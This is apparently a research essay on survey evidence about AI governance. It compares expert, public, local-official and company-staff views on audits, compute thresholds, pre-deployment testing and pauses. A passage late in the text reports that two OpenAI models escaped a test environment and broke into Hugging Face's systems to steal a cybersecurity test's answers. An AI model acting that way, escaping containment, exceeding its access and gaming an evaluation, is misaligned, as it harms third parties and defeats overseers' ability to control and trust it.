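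Their comments help explain why compute divided the experts. Twenty-five participants called it an imperfect guide to risk, and 14 warned that a fixed number would soon become outdated, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. But 19 valued compute as a rough sign of a model's capabilities that regulators could use before its release. Three thought compute thresholds were enough on their own, while 26 wanted to combine them with other types. Several of these other types were unrelated to model size. For example, 14 participants suggested thresholds based on where people use a system and how many people it reaches.

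One participant warned that if governments set a compute threshold too high, the reporting rules would not cover models that already cause harm. People with the two agendas could plausibly disagree over this. A program that screens job applicants can take little computing power to train and still discriminate against thousands of people, so a law that applies only above a compute threshold could address catastrophic risks but miss much of what concerns people focused on present harms. The thresholds survey cannot show whether the experts' views on compute differed by agenda.

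On what should follow a breach, 15 participants proposed continuous monitoring and testing, 13 proposed rules on accountability and liability, and 5 proposed mandatory outside evaluation through licensing or certification. These counts show which ideas participants mentioned, but they do not measure support. The 40 who did not mention outside evaluation may have favoured it, opposed it or not thought about it.

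The consultation was not a poll of the public either. Participants volunteered after seeing a blog post, an email or a LinkedIn post, and they generally had to log in to comment. Many were specialists, including Sara Hooker, whose critique of compute thresholds was among the papers that participants recommended most often, and Francesca Rossi, a co-chair of the OECD expert group behind the consultation. At least four participants were also named as respondents to the expert survey, so the two sets of responses partly reflect the same people's opinions.

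## Researchers, officials and the public asked the same questions

The teams behind the 2023 and 2024 expert surveys chose whom to invite, so high agreement in those surveys may not extend beyond the circles the teams knew. Researchers can address this by starting from a public list, such as people who published papers at a conference or who hold a certain elected office. Such a list also includes people who dislike regulation or have never thought about it. Researchers have used such lists to survey machine-learning authors, a wider group of AI experts, and local officials in the United States. The first two groups answered some of the same questions as the American public, or similar ones.

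### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between two groups is fair only if both answer the same question at about the same time. Otherwise a gap between them may come from the wording or from events between the two surveys. Opinion on AI can change quickly. The Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked US adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. Surveying experts on the first date and the public on the second could have produced a 14-point gap even if the two groups had held the same views throughout.

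Surveys that draw their sample from a list can have low response rates because strangers often ignore emails. Only 17% of the machine-learning authors and 12% of Pew's AI experts responded, compared with 55% of the people invited to the 2023 survey of fifty practices. If all 41 people who did not respond to the 2023 survey opposed outside audits, 54% of those invited would still have supported them. Among Pew's experts, 56% of respondents worried that regulation would not go far enough. If everyone who did not respond disagreed, that would be only about 7% of the people on the list. Neither extreme is likely, but using a list reduces the researchers' influence on the sample while making the results depend more on who chooses to answer.

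### Machine-learning authors in 2019

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at two leading conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. The list of researchers was public, so the team could compare respondents with non-respondents. Respondents were more likely to work in academia and had somewhat weaker citation records, but the share of men was similar, at 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents.

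Respondents to this survey rated the statement that "machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review". The survey defined this review as a strong norm or policy of holding serious discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. The definition did not specify who would take part or whether they could stop a paper. In total, 59% of respondents agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat.

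In the 2023 survey of invited experts, 98% agreed that AI companies should review research internally before publication, 39 points more than agreed with a similar statement in the 2019 survey. This gap is only weak evidence that the invited experts were unusually supportive, because the surveys were more than three years apart and the earlier statement also covered universities, where many of the 2019 respondents worked. Better evidence comes from within the 2019 sample, where Zhang and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with AI safety, or who wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support the review. A survey that invites mainly safety specialists should therefore find more support for such a measure than one that invites machine-learning authors in general.

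The survey also asked authors, "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?", and 68% said it should have more priority. It defined AI safety broadly, as work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so someone worried about unreliable medical software could support it as readily as someone worried about loss of control. In a similar 2016 survey, 47% wanted more priority for AI safety, but that survey defined the field as research aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI, and its examples included long-term existential risks. Zhang and colleagues therefore caution that the different definitions may explain some of the 21-point rise.

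The team compared the surveyed researchers' answers with those from a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults. Both groups rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how important it was over the next ten years for "tech companies and governments to carefully manage" each of 13 issues. Both put data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of autonomous vehicles among their top five. Neither group consistently gave more importance than the other to present harms or to AI safety. The surveyed researchers gave less importance than the public to bias in hiring and to value alignment, which the survey defined as making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. They gave slightly more importance to bias in criminal justice and to failures of critical AI systems.

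The widest gap concerned the risks of competition between the United States and China, which the surveyed researchers rated at 1.77 and the public at 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the researchers took the risk seriously but doubted that companies and governments could reduce it by careful management. The ratings alone cannot show whether the gap reflects such doubts or disagreement about how serious the risk is.

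The groups also differed over whom to trust. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, and to rate how much they trusted each to do so in the public's best interests. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), researchers gave the United Nations 1.74, while the public gave it 1.06. The public gave the US military 1.56, but researchers working in the United States gave it only 0.73. Researchers gave their highest ratings, all above 2, to non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations.

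These gaps are large and run in opposite directions, so one group's tendency to give higher scores overall cannot explain both. But the questions did not match exactly. The public rated its confidence in some organisations to develop AI, in others to manage it, and in some to do both. The researchers surveyed also came from many countries, so some of the gap over the United Nations may be between Americans and other nationalities rather than between researchers and the public. The timing of the surveys also matters for OpenAI, which changed from a nonprofit to a partly for-profit company between them.

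When a survey statement about audits does not name the auditor, it matters which institutions respondents trust. A machine-learning researcher may picture a scientific association, and may stop supporting audits if a bill gives the job to a military or intelligence agency. Much of the public may be content with that choice.

### AI experts and US adults in 2024

Pew's paired surveys come much closer to a fair comparison. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults. Most questions were worded identically for both groups. The public responded in August 2024 and the experts between August and October, though most invitations to experts went out on 3 October. Pew surveyed only experts living in the United States to make the comparison more direct.

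To find the experts, Pew listed everyone who had presented or published at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The list had 8,377 names, and Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of them. The conferences included NeurIPS, industry events such as the AI in Finance Summit, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT), and a conference on AI, ethics and society. Because of the last two, the list covered many people likely to hold the present-harm agenda. None of the conferences is clearly about catastrophic risks, so researchers with that agenda probably entered the list mainly through general conferences such as NeurIPS. Some respondents were experts only in a loose sense, since 40% were students. Two-thirds of respondents worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company.

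The public's response rate was far higher, at 91%, but it covers only people already on Pew's panel. Only 11% of the people Pew approached answered its recruitment surveys, 73% of those invited to join the panel agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active. Multiplying these three rates by the 91% gives an overall response rate of about 3%. Pew then weighted the public's answers to match the adult population by age, education, party and other traits. It could not do this for the experts because nobody knows the make-up of that group.

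Pew's main question on regulation was whether people were more concerned that the US government would "go too far" or "not go far enough" in regulating the use of AI. Respondents could choose either concern or "not sure", and Pew varied the order of the two concerns. This format makes the result less vulnerable than a Likert rating to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

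| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned that regulation will not go far enough | 56% | 58% |
| More concerned that regulation will go too far | 28% | 21% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
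| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% | 35% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than to harm them personally | 76% | 24% |

Experts and the public were almost equally likely to fear that regulation would be too weak, though more experts feared it would go too far and more of the public were unsure. The two groups disagreed sharply about AI's likely effects. Gender explains little of that gap, even though men made up 74% of the experts and were more optimistic than the women. Among the experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. With equal numbers of men and women, about 42% of the experts would have felt this way, still far above the public's 11%.

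At least 32% of experts both expected to benefit personally from AI and feared too little regulation, since 76% held the first view and 56% held the second (76 + 56 − 100 = 32). This suggests that support for regulation is not limited to pessimists.

The two groups could therefore reach a similar view of regulation from different expectations, as in an incompletely theorized agreement. But the question does not define the regulation. An expert may have wanted rules against bias while a member of the public wanted protection for jobs. The phrase "regulating its use" also suggests employers, police forces and hospitals that use AI, and may not bring to mind a company testing a model before release. Someone who wants only modest rules but expects the government to make none would also say that the government will not go far enough.

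McClain and colleagues report that 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Pew broke down the experts' answers by gender, age and employer but not by conference, so its results do not show whether NeurIPS and FAccT authors wanted the same regulation.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

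*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares officials' answers to the same questions at two dates and between two parties. The nonprofit CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In the spring of 2022, 524 officials completed the survey. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, a new sample of 504 completed it. The respondents were mostly older white men, and 57% were Republicans.

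The officials used a Likert scale to rate whether the government should regulate AI.

| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. A change in the party mix cannot explain the overall rise in support, because the 2023 sample had a slightly larger share of Republicans, which should have lowered it. ChatGPT is a plausible cause, though Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other events in the same year. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023.

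The officials' 74% can't fairly be compared with the 58% of US adults who told Pew that they feared too little regulation to show that officials are keener on regulation than voters, because the questions were different. Someone could agree that the government should regulate AI and still worry more that it will go too far.

The officials also judged whether specific federal policies would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050. Support was highest for stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining for workers at risk from automation (76%), and regulation to ensure that deployed AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair" (72%). Smaller majorities favoured stronger antitrust policy (58%), stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions (55%), and audits for bias in AI systems used for hiring (52%). But 58% rejected a universal basic income, and more officials opposed than supported a ban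 on facial recognition by law enforcement. A tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised every figure, but that tendency alone would not have produced such different levels of support.

The phrase "safe, robust, and fair" combines the concerns of both agendas, so the 72% support for that statement doesn't show which concerns an official shared. Support was 20 points lower for the statement on hiring audits, which names one measure, one setting and one harm. The added detail may explain part of the drop, but the two statements also differ in subject. Some officials who want AI to be safe may consider bias in hiring a minor problem or a matter for employers.

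The 52% is also uncertain. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, chosen at random, so about 340 people rated the hiring audit. That gives a margin of error of around 5 points, so true support among officials of this kind could be slightly below half.

Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar risks and benefits from AI, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of policies to deal with them, including hiring audits. Pew found that experts and the public held very different expectations of AI but were about equally worried about weak regulation. People can therefore agree on regulation without sharing the same worries about AI, and people who fear the same harm may still disagree about how much government should do. That disagreement limits what any audit could achieve by addressing both agendas' concerns.

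More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and most thought their local government was unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. Their ratings were therefore first reactions to proposed federal policies, which they would not have to write or enforce.

### Majorities in favour, but few questions on audits

In the list-based surveys, concern about weak rules and support for stronger ones extended well beyond the experts whom AI governance researchers tend to invite. A majority of each group answered in favour on the main questions about review, safety or regulation. These majorities were mostly between 55% and 75%, well below the 98% that several practices received in 2023. Nobody in these surveys rated the 2023 statements, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the choice of respondents.

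There is much less evidence on particular measures. Hatz and colleagues asked about one kind of audit by name, for discrimination in hiring rather than the dangers of a new model. Zhang and colleagues asked about pre-publication review, which resembles pre-deployment testing but applies to research papers instead of products. Pew did not ask experts or the public to rate any specific measure of this kind. None of the three studies reports a question on telling governments or other companies about accidents and near misses.

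Asking different groups the same questions may be part of the reason the questions lack detail. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that she keeps survey questions broad and avoids jargon that many respondents would struggle with. A question for both machine-learning professors and retired shop workers can hardly mention third-party audits without explaining them. Questions that everyone can answer easily tend to reveal less about who respondents think should test a model, what the tests should look for, and what should happen as a result. Surveys of only researchers or officials could use more exact wording.

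## What is known of AI company staff and AI ethics scholars

Whether one measure can serve both agendas depends heavily on AI company staff, who would have to run the tests and open their models to auditors, and on AI ethics scholars, who have done much to define the present-harm agenda. Yet there is less survey evidence on either group than on the American public.

A short search, with two queries to a preprint archive and one to the web, found no survey on governance measures that samples either authors at the main AI ethics conferences or company staff in general. Such surveys may exist, since a search this brief could easily miss them.

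### The nearest surveys

Both groups appear within larger samples. The 2023 survey of fifty practices included 25 company staff, who rated the practices highly, but its team had sought experts in AGI safety and governance. McClain and colleagues invited authors from three conferences on AI ethics and fairness but did not report those authors' answers separately.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger survey, based on responses from 4,260 researchers. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers in four technical fields, such as machine learning and computer vision. The stated response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but the team analysed responses from 4.3% of those invited. Just under a quarter of respondents worked in industry or the public sector.

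Respondents wrote down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and 4.0% alignment and control, while 4.5% named bias and 4.0% privacy. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), which could belong to either the safety or the ethics agenda. Many AI researchers may therefore identify with neither, although a person whose main worry is misinformation can still take extinction seriously. Almost all respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but people who share that aim may still disagree about audits.

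*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a field scan of algorithmic auditing cited in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), concerns people closer to the present-harm agenda. Some algorithmic auditors look for discrimination, so their field overlaps with AI ethics. But auditors have a professional interest in audits, so even unanimous support from them would be weak evidence of what ethics scholars think.

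### Two groups of co-authors

This gap may exist partly because AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, which they found using keywords and a language model. Among authors with at least two papers, 73.5% of safety researchers' co-authorship links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were within their own field.

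These two figures produce the overall figure of 83.1% only if the network has just two groups. For every link between the groups, there would be about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics, and (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%. But the paper classifies 51% of these authors as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both fields, so the calculation probably left them out or assigned each of them to one side. Either choice understates contact between the fields, because mixed authors are the most likely to connect them. The separation still looks real, since random links between two groups of this size would stay within one group only about half the time.

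Another prominent result is weak evidence of a division between the fields. The abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between them, but the results concern authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people therefore connect most of this network, and the division between the fields adds little to their importance. Better evidence is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers are within five co-author links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

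Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest how a sample can become skewed when researchers invite people they know, though the two did not study surveys. If a team of safety researchers listed 92 experts, as many as the 2023 team invited, by following its own co-authorship links at random, about 24 would be ethics researchers. If it followed links from anywhere in the network, about 41 would be. The first list would have around 40% fewer ethics researchers without anyone meaning to exclude them.

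Those 24 ethics researchers would also be unrepresentative, because all of them would have written papers with safety researchers. They would probably be more sympathetic to the catastrophic-risk agenda than their colleagues are, so their support for a measure could make the two communities look closer than they are. If an ethics team compiled the list, the safety researchers on it would be unrepresentative in the same way.

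This model is crude, because people also know each other through employers, funders and friends. It also can't fully explain the 2023 sample, where the share of people focused on present harms was probably much lower than 24 in 92. The team's decision to look for experts in AGI safety and governance probably mattered more.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Open letters offer further evidence of what company staff want. On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They worried that AI systems would soon do much of the research needed to build their successors, and that progress would then become too fast for people to understand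 or control.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, although CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The letter does not mention audits, incident reporting or testing before release, so it cannot be used to confirm the survey results on those measures.

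It is hard to tell what share of staff the signatories represent. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the number of signatures at 1,224 a day after publication. He also quoted Andrew Trask, who estimated the share at each company by dividing its number of signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
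|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are based on Trask's employee counts, which include people who had never heard of the letter, whereas survey percentages leave out anyone who never received the questions. The 90% or more of staff who did not sign may have opposed the letter, had no opinion or been busy. The Google signatories also include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, but the employee count of 10,219 is far too small to cover all of Google. At most, the signatures set a minimum for how many employees support the request.

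Staff may have signed for reasons other than agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing and may have pleased their managers. That could help explain Anthropic's high share, but Anthropic may also attract more people who worry about catastrophe.

Others may have agreed with the letter and stayed silent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains that employees might withhold concerns from outside reviewers because they may gain financially when their company's value rises, or because they fear breaking a confidentiality agreement or getting into legal trouble. The same pressures could discourage people from signing a public letter. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day of publication, in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of its 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) withheld their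 names. An anonymous survey would reduce some of this pressure and also count the people who disagree.

### One request, many reasons

The 2023 survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons, but seventy of the letter's signatories on that list added public comments, and the reasons they gave sometimes conflict. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors continue. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, objected that many slowdown proposals would put control of AI in a few hands.

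A few commenters raised concerns from the present-harm agenda. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation now, citing risks to labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta listed discrimination and privacy violations alongside loss of human control. The 70 people who commented may not be typical of the other signatories, but their comments show that company staff can make the same request for very different reasons. This is close to an incompletely theorized agreement, although the signatories agreed only to develop tools and left open what those tools would do.

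The vague wording was probably deliberate. thezvi praises the letter for letting people sign without accepting a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either current security failures or the replacement of humanity. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but wrote that the meaning of pacing needed to be much clearer. Carroll and Moore might well disagree about a specific government proposal, such as a limit on the computing power companies may use for training.

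### What the ethics scholars asked for

The clearest comparable statement from AI ethics scholars is older and comes from far fewer people. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, the scholars who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). They accused the letter's supporters of diverting attention from worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power to imaginary risks.

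They asked for regulation that would make companies:

- show clearly when people are looking at AI-generated media
- document and disclose their training data and model architectures
- take responsibility for what their products generate

They also wanted a say for the people whom AI affects most, such as migrants, gig workers and artists.

Few of these demands match statements that experts have rated. None of the fifty statements in the 2023 survey was that companies should label AI-generated media or disclose their training data. The demand to include affected people has a closer match in the 2024 thresholds survey, where most respondents wanted them on the panels that set thresholds. The scholars also wanted companies to bear the burden of making their tools safe. A similar statement, that companies should have the main responsibility for safeguards, was among the five that most divided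 respondents to the thresholds survey. Perhaps some respondents feared that this would let companies regulate themselves, which the scholars did not want either.

Some of the practices closest to what these scholars wanted were extras that individual respondents to the 2023 survey proposed, and nobody rated them. The survey therefore measured support for the catastrophic-risk agenda's usual measures much better than support for those the scholars wanted.

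The scholars did not mention audits, incident reporting or testing before release, but this is weak evidence that they opposed them. They were replying to the pause letter, which had called for auditing and certification, and they said they agreed with several of its recommendations, including one on tracing and watermarking AI-generated media. Their insistence on transparency and accountability would fit an audit with public results better than a confidential test of whether a model can help make a weapon.

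Their statement is a reason not to assume that AI safety and ethics researchers agree because they criticise the same companies. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the 2023 pause as evidence that the two groups share a critique of unrestrained AI development. The scholars who made the statement also wanted restraint, but they rejected the reasons given for the pause and considered the letter harmful. They also argued that academics who depend on money from Silicon Valley should not make such decisions. By that standard, even near-unanimous agreement in a survey of AI experts would be a poor basis for regulation unless the people whom AI affects also had a say.

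### Pausing in principle and in practice

In the 2023 survey, 92% of respondents supported the statement that AI companies should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This can be compared with what companies have done since. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan, the models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

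Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. Axios' later *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a pause in parts of OpenAI's frontier-model development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training by early September.

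These pauses are broadly in line with the 2023 statement, but the statement left much open. It assumed that a company would discover the danger itself, whereas Hugging Face detected and contained this intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. The statement also did not define "sufficiently dangerous". OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy. Some outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have crossed that threshold, but in late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. A company that judges its own models can pause some training without accepting that its pledge requires it to pause all development.

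The statement did not mention competitors either. "Pacing the Frontier" argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Trump administration opposes a pause for a similar reason. Axios quoted the Treasury as saying, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause". OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes pause part of its work despite this pressure, at least after a serious incident. A long halt to all frontier training would cost much more, and some of the 92% may have supported pausing only if rivals paused too.

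## Public opinion after hearing arguments for and against

Respondents to most of the surveys covered so far rated a measure without hearing any arguments against it. Some might have answered differently if they had first heard the argument that testing would delay useful products or that officials would do it badly. In 2024 and 2025, the Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, presented Americans with arguments for and against AI proposals before asking whether they supported them. In 2026 it asked shorter versions of many of the same questions without the arguments, which gives a rough idea of how much difference the arguments make.

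### How the method works

Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the method a "policymaking simulation" because respondents go through some of what a legislator does before a vote. For a typical proposal, they:

1. read a briefing on the problem and the proposed solution
2. read paired arguments for and against, and rate how convincing each one is
3. rate the proposal from 0 ("not at all acceptable") through 5 ("just tolerable") to 10 ("very acceptable")
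4. say whether they favour or oppose it

Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the text to check that the briefing was balanced and the arguments were the strongest available, and the team revised it in response. The first survey, published in March 2024, covered 3,610 registered voters. The second covered 1,202 adults, ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025, and took about 20 minutes to answer.

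The briefing also lets the team ask about measures in more detail than Pew does, because it can explain technical terms first.

### A test that AI programs must pass

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full questionnaire and results of the second survey. The survey's main proposal was pre-deployment testing for new AI programs that make decisions with significant effects on people, such as who gets a loan, food stamps or a job, and whose medical treatment an insurer will cover. The government, or an outside body it had verified, would test whether a program follows regulations and best practices, protects private data, resists hacking and avoids unintended bias. A program that failed could not go into general use.

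Unlike most statements in the 2023 survey of fifty practices, the Maryland proposal specifies who does the testing, what is tested and what happens after a failure. It would also let the government block a release, so it is closer to a licence than to the risk assessments by companies that 98% of the experts surveyed in 2023 supported.

Even so, 79% of respondents favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents. Fewer respondents (70%) rated its acceptability above 5, or "just tolerable", while 15% chose exactly 5 and 15% chose a lower number. At least 9% of respondents (79 − 70), or about one supporter in nine, therefore favoured the proposal while rating it no better than "just tolerable".

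### People convinced by both sides

Respondents read five arguments for the tests and five against, and majorities found all ten convincing.

| Argument for | Found it convincing | Argument against | Found it convincing | Convinced by both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should prevent mass harm instead of reacting to it | 83% | The government should wait for clear evidence, since caution hurts innovation | 60% | 43% |
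| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can develop standards faster than the government | 64% | 48% |
| Errors have done serious harm, such as false accusations of benefit fraud | 84% | Existing laws already make companies liable | 62% | 46% |
| Companies have used AI to harm customers, such as by rejecting valid insurance claims | 82% | Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59% | 41% |
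| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 77% | Officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Of every 100 respondents, 83 found the first argument for the tests convincing and 17 did not. Sixty found the first argument against the tests convincing, so at least 43 of them must have found both convincing (60 − 17 = 43). The true figure could be as high as 60, if everyone convinced by the argument against was also convinced by the argument for.

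These people may have been ambivalent. Someone can reasonably believe that tests would both prevent harm and slow innovation, and decide that the harm matters more. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, offers a similar interpretation in its report *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commenting that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI.

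Acquiescence could produce the same overlap, because respondents who want to be agreeable or finish quickly may call every argument convincing. But acquiescence alone should make arguments for and against do equally well, and the argument for the tests did better in all five pairs, by between 8 and 23 points. The team had also removed anyone who gave the same answer throughout, which excludes the most careless respondents but not people with a milder tendency to agree.

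The differences between political groups suggest that the results partly reflect a tendency to agree with whatever one reads. Independents were 7 to 14 percentage points less likely than Republicans to find each of the ten arguments convincing. If the two groups had differed only in their opinion of regulation, independents should have rated one side's arguments lower and the other side's higher. Republicans may have been more inclined to agree with any argument. They may also have been more engaged with the subject, since 73% of them had read or heard "a lot" or "some" about recent developments in AI, compared with 53% of independents.

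These answers may also have an innocent explanation, because a respondent can find an argument "convincing" without accepting its conclusion. Most of the arguments also combined several claims. The first argument against the tests was that AI programs are nothing like new drugs, that businesses would pass the cost on to consumers, and that caution would hurt innovation. Someone who accepted only the point about cost could fairly have called it "somewhat convincing", as 40% did, while 20% found it "very convincing".

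Ambivalence probably explains more of the overlap than acquiescence does, because the arguments for testing consistently convinced more people than those against, but the published percentages aren't enough to confirm this. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024), the university's archived copy of the first survey, includes a public data file of individual answers. A researcher could use it to count the people convinced by both sides and look at their other answers. Ratings near 5 would point to ambivalence, while high ratings for every proposal on every subject would point to acquiescence.

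### Audits and training data

In 2025, 78% favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use for the same kinds of decision, either directly or through independent third parties. Companies would have to fix any problems the auditors found. Again, 70% rated the proposal above 5. The 2023 expert survey instead asked about audits that companies would commission themselves before releasing a model. Respondents in 2025 had just read ten arguments about testing but none about audits in particular, so the 78% is weaker evidence that support survives objections than the 79% for testing.

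Disclosure of training data had slightly less support. Under this proposal, companies would have to tell the government, on request, what data they had used to train a program and how they had obtained it. In total, 74% were in favour and 65% rated it above 5. One argument for disclosure was that tests and audits examine only a program's outputs and can't cover all the possible ones. The most successful argument against it, which 66% found convincing, was that the government should need a judge's permission to search a company's property.

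This is some of the first evidence in these surveys on a measure that the "Stochastic Parrots" scholars specifically asked for, though the Maryland proposal would inform only the government, while the scholars wanted transparency more generally.

### Which agenda the tests serve

The testing proposal belongs mainly to the present-harm agenda. Kull and colleagues link it to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, and to the European Union's AI Act. Whether the proposal covers a program depends on the decisions the program makes, regardless of how capable it is. A company would not have to test a general-purpose model that helps people make pathogens before releasing it, as long as nobody intended to use the model for loans, hiring or similar decisions. If someone did, the testers would check for bias, weak security and breaches of regulations, but they might not check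 for dangerous knowledge unless the proposal's "best practices" required it.

Respondents found two other arguments for the tests more persuasive than discrimination. The argument about people falsely accused of fraud was "very convincing" to 47%, and the one about rejected insurance claims to 45%, compared with 33% for the argument about bias between groups. Perhaps more respondents could imagine being falsely accused or having a claim rejected. All three are present harms, but a test designed mainly to compare error rates between groups might miss the failures that respondents found most alarming.

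Some respondents may also have had catastrophe in mind. The briefing they saw before the proposal included warnings that AI might help bad actors take down energy grids, and that some experts feared programs humans could not control. It described these concerns as "long term or hypothetical", noted that other experts thought them exaggerated, and then covered existing harms. The first argument for testing referred to harm to "millions of people, even in ways we can't yet anticipate". A person worried about loss of control could support the proposal for that reason, even though the tests would do little about it.

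The briefing also twice compared the tests with those for new drugs before respondents saw any arguments. This comparison favors the proposal, because most people know that drugs need approval and the briefing did not mention that drug trials can take years and cost a great deal. The briefing also described the main alternative as acting only after a product has harmed consumers. The first argument against testing rejected the comparison with drugs, but respondents had already seen the comparison in what looked like neutral background.

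### An international agency for the largest AI projects

One question in the 2024 survey was much closer to the catastrophic-risk agenda. It was about a treaty on "large-scale AI programs", which the briefing described as highly intelligent and autonomous programs that some experts fear could escape human control and cause massive harm. Countries that signed would agree on rules to ensure that people could always shut such programs down and hackers could not misuse them. An international agency would inspect the projects, and countries would have to disclose information about them.

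The briefing said that some experts thought these fears unrealistic, but also that more than half of the AI experts in a recent survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction. After reading one argument for the treaty and one against, 77% of respondents wanted the United States to work towards it. Support was 71% among Republicans and 84% among Democrats.

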